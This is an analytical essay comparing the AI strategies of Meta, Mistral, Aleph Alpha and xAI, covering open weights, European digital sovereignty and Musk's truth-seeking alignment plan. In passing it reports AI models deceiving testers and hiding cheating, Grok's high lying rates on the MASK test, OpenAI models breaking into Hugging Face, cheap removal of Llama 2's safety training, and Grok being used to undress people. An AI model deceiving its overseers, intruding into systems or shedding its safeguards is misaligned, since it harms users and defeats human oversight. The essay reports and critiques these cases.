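### Balance of power as the foundation of safety

Zuckerberg argues in the August essay that much safety research is mistaken if its goal is to make one very powerful system behave well for everyone. People disagree about what matters, he says, so a single superintelligence would have to favor some people's values and could not be benevolent to all. He concludes that safety must come from many systems with different owners, which would check one another as competing interests do in a democracy or a market. He had outlined the same idea in a Wall Street Journal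 article, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

His main example is a courtroom. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he argues, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford better lawyers. He makes the same argument about hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

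Zuckerberg argues that because criminals would have AI too, defenders must always have more of it. Security agencies could run the same models on far more computing power, and would sometimes have better models. He proposes that labs share models with the government during training, so that the government can strengthen critical systems before the public gets access. He would counter biological weapons mainly by controlling dangerous materials and developing treatments faster.

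This view also changes what he means by alignment. He wants an agent to share its user's goals rather than its developer's, within legal and safety limits. He argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, the industry will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. That doesn't follow, because people can adopt a product that harms them, and an agent that was good at misleading its users might be very popular.

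Zuckerberg also acknowledges that the balance could fail if a self-improving system learned to get 100 times as much intelligence from each data centre, because it could then overpower everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and others build enough computing power to keep up with self-improving systems while using most of it for people's own goals. But a lab that fears falling behind would be tempted to shift computing power from those goals to AI self-improvement, and the essay proposes nothing to stop this.

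On Zuckerberg's theory, the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself. He said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that centralisation worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about". A company that sells access to its best model is not keeping it to itself in this sense, so Muse Wonder is consistent with the 2026 essay. It fits less well with the 2024 letter, in which spreading AI meant publishing the weights.

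### Agents that Meta controls, weights that nobody can recall

Most of the power that Zuckerberg promises people would come through agents run by Meta. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that "access is not power", since using an agent from one of the world's largest platforms does not give people control over AI. A critique titled *The Future is for Everyone Meta* compares such an agent to a terminal connected to the king's computer. It also argues that there are alternatives to both control by a small elite and distribution by Meta, such as governments requiring independent audits or making companies liable for harm.

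In answer, Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people tell their agents. That would be a large change from Meta's current policies, which, according to Axios, let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with its assistant, apart from those in a recently added incognito mode. But Meta would still choose the model and set the rules, and it could withdraw the service. The advertising site PPC Land points out that the essay never mentions advertising, which gives Meta a reason to influence what users buy. Zuckerberg also promises that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases, but he controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect them.

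Open weights answer this objection much better. Someone who has downloaded Muse Glimmer can change it, store their data locally and keep using it whatever Meta decides. Outside researchers can study the model directly, and defenders can use it without a supplier's permission. Zuckerberg writes that companies relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during security incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who called Zuckerberg out of touch, agreed that open models help protect voting and benefits systems from AI-assisted hackers. But he also said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

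The case against open weights is that a developer gives up the monitoring and repairs that OpenAI relies on after a release, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Extra safety training may make this harder, but Meta cannot repair copies it doesn't control.

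This particularly weakens Zuckerberg's plan for biological risks. He writes that bad actors have rarely used the knowledge they already have, and that labs should adjust if harmful examples emerge. Meta could adjust a hosted model, but if the harm came from published weights, it could only withhold the next model. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a columnist who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, similarly criticizes the essay for never explaining how to handle a disaster that nobody can learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic. The analogy with lawyers fails here because, while defenders can often patch software within days, a vaccine takes much longer, and a million well-intentioned people with the same model don't cancel out the harm done by one person who releases a pathogen.

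Supporters of open weights can reply that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds. When Meta published Muse Spark Open, anyone could already download stronger Chinese models, so a terrorist probably gained little from it. This is a good defence of that release, but it works only while a lab trails the best open models. It would not apply to Muse Wonder if that model is as strong as Lambert thinks.

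Answering either objection makes the other harder for Meta to answer. Meta can correct an agent it hosts because it keeps power over that agent. Releasing open weights gives people real power over a model, but Meta can then no longer correct it. Zuckerberg applies the idea of broad distribution to both, which hides how much safety or independence he gives up in each case.

### What changed at each turn

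When Zuckerberg warned about openness in July 2025, citing the approach of superintelligence, Meta still had strong commercial reasons to keep publishing its models, because its competitive position had worsened and it was not yet selling them. The warning is therefore some evidence that his view of the danger had changed. But Meta was also spending enormous sums on its new team, and a general warning about safety let the company keep future models private without committing it to anything.

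Danger is a poor explanation for Meta's decision to close Muse Spark nine months later. Meta described the model as small and fast by design and already hoped to open its successors, which would presumably be more capable. It published a later version in October. If the first Spark was too dangerous to publish, the later one should have been more so, unless extra safety training or the spread of Chinese models had reduced the risk of publishing it. Meta's move into selling access fits the timing better, and the new staff may have made the decision easier.

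Meta's competitive position explains its partial return to open weights better than its business model does, since Meta was selling more access by then. It had become competitive among closed models but had lost its lead among open ones to Chinese labs. Open releases also gave Zuckerberg a political argument. In the August essay, he asked Washington to loosen limits on training data and distillation so that American open models could lead. Platformer notes that looser rules would also help Meta fight copyright lawsuits and learn from its rivals' models. European law probably mattered less. The EU's AI Act spares open-source models some paperwork, but Constantin observes that this exemption does not cover frontier models.

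Zuckerberg expressed his fear of concentrated power in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and nothing suggests that he abandoned it. His remedy changed from giving developers the weights to giving everyone an agent while publishing some weights.

### Openness from behind, or a limited conviction

Sceptics think Meta is open when it is behind. This explains the Llama years and Meta's decision to publish Muse Spark Open while keeping Wonder closed, but it explains the period in between less well. Meta was further behind after Llama 4 than before it, yet it became more cautious, then closed Muse Spark while still trailing the leaders. It also released its largest open model in the same week as its strongest closed ones. A stronger version of the sceptics' view is that Meta gives away what it cannot sell for much. That explains why Meta closed Muse Spark, but not its July 2025 warning, which came before it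 had anything new to sell.

Another possibility is that Zuckerberg sincerely wants to spread AI widely, but within limits. This explains why he has kept making the argument through several changes of policy, and why he told Patel in 2024 that some models might be too dangerous to release. It does not explain why the limits changed when Meta began selling access, or why the licence for Muse Spark Open sets a revenue threshold, which protects Meta's income but does nothing for safety. If he stops acting on this belief whenever it would cost Meta money, outsiders cannot distinguish it from commercial calculation.

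Publishing Muse Wonder's weights while customers still paid for it would be much stronger evidence that Meta believes in open weights, though it would be the company's riskiest release yet. Meta gave away its best models in the Llama years, but it was not yet trying to sell them.

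## Mistral: open weights and European independence

Meta could give its models away because advertising paid for them. Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, had no other business, so it had to make money from technology it partly gave away. It mostly does so by selling control over the AI they use to companies and governments that don't want to depend on an American supplier. Its founders believed in European independence from the start, but they are also better placed to sell independence than anything else.

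### Three researchers and a pitch memo

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from DeepMind, where he was a lead author of Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between a model's size and its training data. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters but beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, because it was trained on far more text. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had led work on the first Llama at Meta. The three had met at university, according to Contrary Research.

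Mistral raised €105 million within four weeks of launching, before it had a product. *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* (Smith and Lewin, 2023) reports that some people saw the company as a European rival to OpenAI, while others thought its investors were losing their judgement.

In their 2023 pitch, *mistral.ai strategic memo*, Mistral AI's founders argued that a small team could compete because very few people knew how to train large models. They said they could train models 10 to 100 times more efficiently than public methods allowed, and promised the best technology within four years. That September they released Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) compared it with earlier models that scored above 60% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The smallest such model in 2021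 was Gopher, so the size needed to reach that score had fallen by a factor of 40 in two years.

This is good evidence that any given level of ability soon becomes cheap to achieve, but not that a small team can stay at the frontier, because larger labs can use the same methods on more chips. The founders partly conceded this in the memo, writing that overtaking OpenAI would later take major investment.

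They also believed that openness gives users control. A business that uses a closed model sends its data to a system it cannot inspect, and the supplier decides what the model will refuse and what tone it takes. If the business has the weights, it can change the refusals and tone itself and keep its data in-house.

The founders' third belief was that the lack of a serious European contender was "a major geopolitical issue", and they warned that data sent abroad could fall under foreign law. Mensch told the New York Times in 2024 that it wasn't safe to trust American competitors to set the ground rules for AI.

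The founders wrote in the memo that they would keep "the strongest and most specialised models" for customers who negotiated access.

### Mensch's doubts about AGI and extinction

Mensch does not share the expectation of AGI that led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said in the same interview, adding that as a strong atheist he did not believe in it. Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, notes that Mensch still expected AI to force workers to retrain within about two years. Hogg also suggests that Mensch's wish for light regulation may explain some of his doubts about AI's dangers.

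He has since become more combative. In June 2026 he called his American rivals' warnings "marketing of fear" meant to entrench monopolies (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). In September, a day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, he said the American safety debate had been a cover for some competitors' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down. But *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes him saying that AI agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them.

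Mensch accepts that agents misbehave, but treats this as an engineering problem competent suppliers can solve. The charge of negligence had some basis after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But it doesn't refute the warnings of danger, because a careless lab is more worrying if the technology is also dangerous.

His own claims about AI's importance have grown too. In an October 2026 essay, "Build or surrender", he wrote that leaving frontier models to America and China would lock Europe into economic dependence "unprecedented in the history of civilizations". These views are compatible, because a technology could dominate an economy without having goals of its own. But since he expects so much from AI himself, he cannot dismiss his rivals just by saying they exaggerate its power.

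### Four questions about digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a country or region to run essential technology without depending on foreign companies or governments. It involves four separate questions:

- Who owns the supplier? Owners can sell the company or stop it from publishing models.
- Where are the computers? A foreign government can more easily seize or disconnect machines on its own territory.
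- Whose law reaches the data? Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored in Europe.
- Who can switch the service off?

The last question was mostly hypothetical until June 2026, when Washington, citing cybersecurity concerns, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions about two weeks later (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). In the meantime, a European hospital or ministry that had built a service on those models could only have switched to another model.

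Suppose a French ministry wants an assistant to summarise citizens' letters about their benefits. It has three main options:

| Question | American model, run by its American supplier in Paris | Mistral model, run by Mistral | Open Mistral model on the ministry's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the supplier? | Mostly American investors | European, American and Asian investors | The same investors, but they matter only for support and new versions |
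| Where are the computers? | France | Mistral's European data centres | The ministry's own premises |
| Whose law reaches the data? | French, EU and American | French and EU; possibly American, through Mistral's US business | French and EU |
| Who can switch it off? | The supplier, or Washington through it | Mistral | The ministry |

If the ministry runs the model itself, open weights therefore let it decide where the model runs, which country's law applies and who can switch it off. But because open weights do not give the ministry a say in who owns Mistral, the owners could still sell the company or stop publishing weights. The ministry would keep its copy, but that copy would slowly fall behind newer models.

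The ministry would also need hardware and people to run the model. Mistral's largest open model, Large 4, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, so the ministry would need at least eight of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips to run it. A much smaller model could probably handle the letters. Either way, the chips would almost certainly be American designs, whose export the US government can restrict. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have capped sales to Poland and several other EU members, but it withdrew the rule before it took effect.

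The last column would look almost the same if the ministry downloaded a Chinese or American open model. Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a post on a software vendor's blog, recommends that Europeans download Chinese models while funding Mistral as infrastructure. A European supplier mainly adds some influence over the next model, and staff who answer to European courts.

Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists four kinds of control: over data, models, computing and the systems a customer uses. The list leaves out ownership of the supplier, where Mistral's own claim to independence is weakest.

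### Mistral Large and the Microsoft deal

Mistral released Mistral 7B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Mixtral, a larger model, followed in December 2023 on the same terms. On 26 February 2024, Mistral released its best model so far, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. The same day, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would sell the model through its Azure cloud and invest €15 million.

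Critics accused Mistral of abandoning openness (Fortune, 2025). Mensch replied that it remained committed to open source and earned money from premium models. The pitch memo shows that the founders had planned from the beginning to hold back their strongest models, which supports his reply. But they had also promised that customers would always have access to a model's internals. Mistral did license the weights of Mistral Large to some customers for use on their own machines. Customers who used it through Azure, however, got the kind of black box in an American company's cloud that the founders had criticised in the memo.

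Mistral has since switched between restrictive and permissive licences. Anyone could download Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, but only for research, and businesses needed a paid licence. Mistral Large 3 came out under Apache 2.0 in December 2025.

### Lobbying on the AI Act

The Microsoft deal caused particular anger in Brussels because Mistral had just spent months lobbying on the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament wanted obligations for the developers of general-purpose models, whatever people used the models for. Mensch argued that the law should regulate products and uses, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister whom the pitch memo listed in the founding team, made a similar case. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

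They got only part of what they wanted. The final Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of open models have less paperwork, but they must still assess and reduce any "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. When Mistral announced the Microsoft deal weeks before Parliament's final vote, some members felt that they had softened the law for a European champion that was already negotiating with a much larger American company.

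Mensch's position follows from his belief that a model is not dangerous in itself and so needs no rules until someone puts it to a risky use. The position also suited Mistral, a small company that could not afford a large compliance department. In July 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, and the same month Mistral agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Mistral evidently found the obligations bearable, and banks and ministries may prefer a supplier that has accepted them.

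### ASML, data centres and the armed forces

In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing advanced chips, became a major shareholder in Mistral by putting €1.3 billion into its €1.7 billion funding round. ASML also took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, according to Kilo.

Mistral also began to build its own data centres. In 2023 the founders had planned to rent 1,536 Nvidia chips from cloud providers. By 2026 the company had borrowed €722 million for centres equipped with Nvidia hardware, with one site near Paris and a €1.2 billion site in Sweden planned for 2027. Mistral could now better assure customers about where its computers were, but much of the money went to Nvidia, an American company.

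Governments and armed forces are natural customers for AI models they can run on infrastructure they control. Mistral partnered with Helsing, a German defence company, in early 2025. By January 2026 it also had a framework agreement with France's armed forces ministry, and the ministry can run Mistral's models on French infrastructure.

Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that Europe had two years before it lost the race. He argued that to rebuild a cloud industry, Europe had to win the profitable AI business first and then move into cheap storage and servers, where margins are thin. French Tech Journal reports that Mistral had 1,000 employees at the time and a revenue target of €1 billion for the end of the year.

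In September Mistral raised another €3 billion, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, with the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as co-lead (Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock joined as new investors. Nvidia and the American venture firms a16z, General Catalyst and Lightspeed invested again.

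### Large 4

Mistral presented Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, on 6 October 2026. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained the model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The model uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, which saves computation but not memory.

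Developers, security specialists and government authorities tested Large 4 for about three weeks before Mistral published the weights. This is a cautious way to release a model that nobody can recall, though Mensch may scoff at his rivals' warnings. The founders had promised staged releases in 2023. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more training during those weeks also improved the model's coding and cyber defence scores.

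Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* calls Large 4 the best open model for coding, but its lead is small. It scored 19.7% on a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code, against 19.3% for a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a cybersecurity index it came third among the open models shown. In a blind comparison of coding answers, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 78% of the prompts. Mensch had said in September that the American lead was "not extremely large", but on this evidence a customer who chooses Mistral for coding still gives up a good deal of quality.

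### Whether Europe should build frontier models at all

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, thinks Europe will gain more from using frontier AI than from building it. Mensch answers that Europe made the same choice with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. He argues that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year.

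Mensch's critics disagree about why Europe should not compete to build the best models. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expects models to converge because developers can cheaply learn from one another's systems. It concludes that nobody can dominate for long and that Europe should concentrate on applications. According to an essay published by VUB, a university in Brussels, the best models now help improve themselves, so a European latecomer cannot compete at the top.

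If Bruegel is right, Mistral can keep up, but Europe has less need for its own model because there will be many good alternatives. Mensch can reply that open alternatives exist only while others choose to publish them, as Meta showed when it kept Muse Spark closed. If the VUB essay is right, dependence is more dangerous than Bruegel thinks, and Mistral probably cannot prevent it. The case for Mistral is strongest between these two scenarios, if the leaders stay ahead but a model some months behind is good enough for most work.

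### Conviction and commercial advantage

The headline of Briefly's *A leading European AI startup says its edge over Silicon Valley* attributes Mistral's edge to the company not being American. Mensch has said that its edge in Europe isn't dramatically smarter models. A founder with no interest in European independence might well have chosen the same strategy, because OpenAI and Google cannot copy it.

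The founders wrote about the reach of foreign law in 2023, three years before Washington cut off Claude, which is some evidence that their concern was sincere. But they were writing to investors, whom they also told that specialising in Europe would make the business easier to defend. They described openness as an "ideological differentiator" from OpenAI that would also help them hire researchers and find customers. Their pitch combined belief and commercial advantage from the beginning, so there is little point in asking which came first.

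The release of Large 4 is better evidence. In 2023 the founders planned to keep their strongest models closed, yet in 2026 Mistral released its flagship's weights within weeks of offering the model to customers. Meta, by contrast, kept Muse Wonder closed. This was a limited sacrifice for Mistral, however. Franzen reported before the release that the weights would come under a custom licence, not Apache 2.0, and a closed Large 4 would have been hard to sell beside free Chinese models of similar quality. Mistral also earns money by running and adapting models for companies, and a popular open model brings in such work.

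Mistral's dependence on Nvidia and foreign investors doesn't prove that its founders are insincere. No European company makes comparable chips, American investors had backed Mistral since its first round, and France can block a foreign takeover of a sensitive technology company. But Mistral has made its customers more independent than it is. A ministry that has downloaded Large 4 can keep using it whatever Washington decides, while Mistral needs a steady supply of American chips to train the next version.

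### Aleph Alpha

Germany's Aleph Alpha started four years earlier with much the same beliefs. Jonas Andrulis, who had worked on AI at Apple, co-founded it in Heidelberg in 2019 to build language models for European companies and governments that wanted to keep control of their data. Smith and Lewin pointed out the resemblance in 2023. Both companies also lobbied against strict rules for models in the AI Act. In November 2023, Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in funding from a group that included Bosch, SAP and the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, though much of it was research funding rather than equity.

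Less than a year later, the company stopped competing to build leading language models. Andrulis told Bloomberg in September 2024 that having a European language model was not enough of a business. It turned to software that helps companies and public bodies use AI, including models built by others. That conclusion is compatible with a belief in sovereignty, because the ministry in the example gets most of its control from running the model itself, whoever trained it.

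Their beliefs therefore cannot explain why Mistral kept building frontier models and Aleph Alpha stopped. Mistral's founders had helped to create Llama and Chinchilla, which let them raise money from American investors before they had a product. They then gave away models that developers around the world adopted, while Aleph Alpha kept its main Luminous models closed and sold mostly to German customers. Aleph Alpha also stopped almost two years before the Claude cut-off, at a time when European governments had less reason to pay for a model of their own. Two companies are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

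## xAI: build fastest and seek truth

Elon Musk has warned about superintelligence since at least 2014, when he compared building AI to "summoning the demon", yet in 2023 he founded xAI and set out to build faster than anyone else. He believes that AI could destroy humanity, that nobody can stop its development, and that the companies already building it cannot be trusted. He concludes that he has to build it himself to have any influence. He also believes, more unusually, that an AI devoted to truth would want humanity to survive.

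### From signing a pause to starting a company

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Thirteen days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and Musk signed it. When he presented xAI that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic.

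Musk gave the biographer Walter Isaacson much the same explanation in October 2026, adding that taking part gave him some chance of correcting the technology's course (Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026)). Anthropic made a similar case for entering the race. Musk told Isaacson it was ironic that OpenAI and Anthropic had each intensified the competition they were meant to make safer, but xAI did the same.

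Musk first registered xAI as a benefit corporation, with a duty to consider the public good. CNBC later reported that the company had dropped that status by May 2024, when he was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

### Why a truth-seeking AI might spare people

xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and Musk derives safety from it. In a 2026 interview, he told Patel that an AI with this goal must be curious, must exist and must want intelligence to spread. It would be curious about where humanity is going. Eliminating people would destroy that information in exchange for a few more robots or solar cells, so the AI would prefer to see humanity grow. Musk likes to compare Earth with Mars, which he finds boring because it is mostly rocks.

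Musk also thinks an AI trained to say things it doesn't believe, or to accept contradictory axioms, could go insane. His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, so it decided to kill them and take their bodies there.

Musk prefers this approach to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use. He doesn't expect people to control a system vastly more intelligent than they are. If he is right, their safety will depend entirely on its values. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Musk still expects humans to become "like pet Labradors".

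### Interesting is not the same as safe

The most serious objection is that even if a superintelligence found people interesting, it might not keep them safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might make half of humanity miserable as a control group, or scan everyone and study simulations instead. It might also learn what it wanted to know and move on to another subject.

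Musk's comparison with rocks is therefore not enough, because people also have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could make with the same resources. When Patel raised this, Musk replied that many copies of one robot would add less variety than humanity does. But Patel pointed out that the AI could build a million different kinds of robots. It might still keep some humans, as Musk expects, but they could be few or have little freedom. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, similarly argues that happy, free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths.

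Seeking truth doesn't guarantee good values either. Patel mentioned the physicists who made real discoveries while working for the Nazis or the Soviet Union. *maximal curiousity is not useful* explains that this is possible because people mostly want truths as a means to some other goal.

Nobody knows how to give an AI exactly this goal anyway. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. In one of Astral Codex Ten's examples, an AI has the goal of knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. It would explore readily during training, but once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system because empty space is easy to know completely.

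Patel also asked about models that cheat on their tasks and hide it. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up. But a model could design a working rocket and still lie to people about what else it had done. Musk's better answer was that xAI is developing tools to trace a model's errors and deceptions to their source, work he said Anthropic had done well.

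Truthfulness has some value for safety, because people can more easily supervise a system that reports honestly on its own actions. Such honesty would help them discover bad goals but not correct them. Musk told Patel that he was dealing in probabilities and that trying was better than not trying.

### How speed became the strategy

xAI started more than seven years after OpenAI. Musk tried to catch up by building data centres faster than anyone else, which makes sense if the scaling hypothesis is right. In its May 2026 prospectus, SpaceX wrote that computing power directly affects how well AI handles complex reasoning. It added that the value of AGI will come from running limitless copies of it, so a company with cheap and plentiful infrastructure could win even after a late start.

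xAI put its first data centre, Colossus, in the shell of a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The first cluster, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, was running after 122 days, and xAI doubled it in another 92. With a second site, Colossus II, the company's computing capacity grew from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 1 gigawatt in March 2026, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Some of the cost of this hurry fell on the neighbours, because xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis before it had air permits for them.

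Musk had run Tesla and SpaceX in much the same way. Isaacson's 2023 biography describes a routine Musk calls "the algorithm": question every requirement, delete whatever you can, simplify the rest, speed it up and automate last. In 2018 Tesla built a car assembly line in a tent because its factory could not keep up. SpaceX lost its first three rockets before the fourth reached orbit. xAI similarly avoided one of the slowest steps in building a data centre by using an existing factory in Memphis.

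This method works when failures are obvious and do little harm. Engineers can learn a lot from a rocket that explodes over the sea. But a chatbot's failures affect its users, and a model that deceives its testers may look like a success.

The buildings also needed far more money than Grok earned. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. It had bought Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, so SpaceX acquired X too in the February merger, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). The AI business, including X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. SpaceX then went public in June. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) reports that it had $15.8 billion in capital spending on AI in one quarter. xAI is now a unit of SpaceX called SpaceXAI.

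Musk told Isaacson that he keeps voting control of his companies so that investors looking for quick profits can't divert long-term projects. xAI has no body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation that could overrule him.

### Fast buildings, slower models

The first four numbered versions of Grok came out nine, six and five months apart, ending with Grok 4 in July 2025. Musk promised Grok 5 by the end of that year, but it was still in training in May 2026. SpaceX has since released smaller updates about every five or six weeks. It introduced Grok 4.5 with Cursor, a coding software company it was buying (Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*).

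Haste may have caused some of the delay. xAI filled Colossus 1 with several generations of chips, which made it hard to train Grok there. The company also faced delays in connecting the site to its other data centres, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). By mid-May 2026, the pretraining team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026). Someone had also deleted important training data by mistake. xAI had been training its coding model on Claude's outputs, and after Anthropic cut off its access, engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary.

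The strategy had made the company excellent at building data centres. SpaceX also agreed to rent spare capacity to two of Grok's main competitors, signing a deal with Anthropic in May for $1.25 billion a month and a similar one with Google in June for $920 million a month. Anthropic's later filings show agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Musk was at first reluctant to enter this business (The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*). In November he reportedly renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026)).

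### Grok's failures and xAI's safety record

Grok has had several public failures:

| Date | What happened | xAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Blamed an employee and reversed the change |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on unrelated subjects | Blamed an unauthorised change, published Grok's instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring |
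| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | Apologised and blamed an update that made Grok echo extremist posts on X |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Users had Grok undress people in photographs, including children | Limited image generation on X to paying users, then blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothes |

In the first three cases, a small change to Grok's instructions or code had large effects that the public noticed first. More careful testing would probably have helped. The image scandal was larger and came from a product that did too little to stop an obvious abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

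xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but it took until 20 August. One of the framework's tests was MASK, which measures how often a model lies under pressure. xAI would accept any rate below 50%. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time and Grok 4.1 did so 49% of the time, which is a strange result for a company whose safety plan depends on truth. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2*, called the framework "no good very bad".

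xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, and published one six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called its approach irresponsible and reckless. They worked for competitors, but the Future of Life Institute had no such motive, and Musk had been one of its major donors. It gave xAI a D in both rounds of its 2025 safety index, while Anthropic got a C+ each time.

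### The charge of political bias

Musk argues that much of what his rivals call safety is political bias. He told Patel that Grok should be "correct, not politically correct". In February 2026 he accused Anthropic's AI of hating white people, Asians, heterosexuals and men. He mocks competitors for calling themselves labs, saying they are "revenue maximizing corporations". During the image scandal, he said critics wanted an excuse for censorship.

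Musk has a point about bias. Even Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their supplement that companies train models to avoid offending users and that this may distort some answers. But Grok's answers are biased too. SpaceX defines truth-seeking as the pursuit of what is objectively true, based on evidence and logic. Yet The New York Times reported that in July 2025, when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next version named low birth rates, one of his long-standing worries. Musk's complaint about bias also doesn't excuse a late safety report or sexualised pictures of children.

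### Fear, rivalry and money

In an interview released in July 2026, Musk advised people to "enjoy the ride" on AI (The News International, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, 2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Musk replied "Dario is right" (Brewster, *'Dario is right'*, 2026). He made no commitment on SpaceX's behalf, and the company released Grok 4.7 nine days later.

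These positions are less contradictory than they look. A country can want all countries to disarm and still build weapons until they do. Musk's fear also seems real, because he expressed it privately long before he had an AI company to promote. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, the vetoed California safety bill, although it would have applied to xAI. But fear doesn't explain why xAI was so careless, since it could have published its safety tests on time without falling behind its competitors.

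Rivalry explains some of Musk's decisions that fear of AI does not. The 2023 letter proposed a six-month pause above a limit that only OpenAI was known to have reached, so the pause would not have slowed xAI and would have given it time to catch up. Musk did business with Anthropic within three months of calling it evil, and Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) interprets the deal partly as a way to hurt Altman. In October he proposed that leading labs let competitors test each new model for a week before release, since nobody is better at finding faults or more eager to find them. He doubted that OpenAI could take part, because he did not trust it. The proposal is sensible, though it would also give a company that is behind an early look at the leaders' models.

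Commercial interest clearly explains the rental deals, but it poorly explains Musk's support for a slowdown. SpaceX now earns a great deal from companies that want more computing power, and a real slowdown could reduce their demand. On the other hand, Musk loses nothing by agreeing with the chief executive of a major customer.

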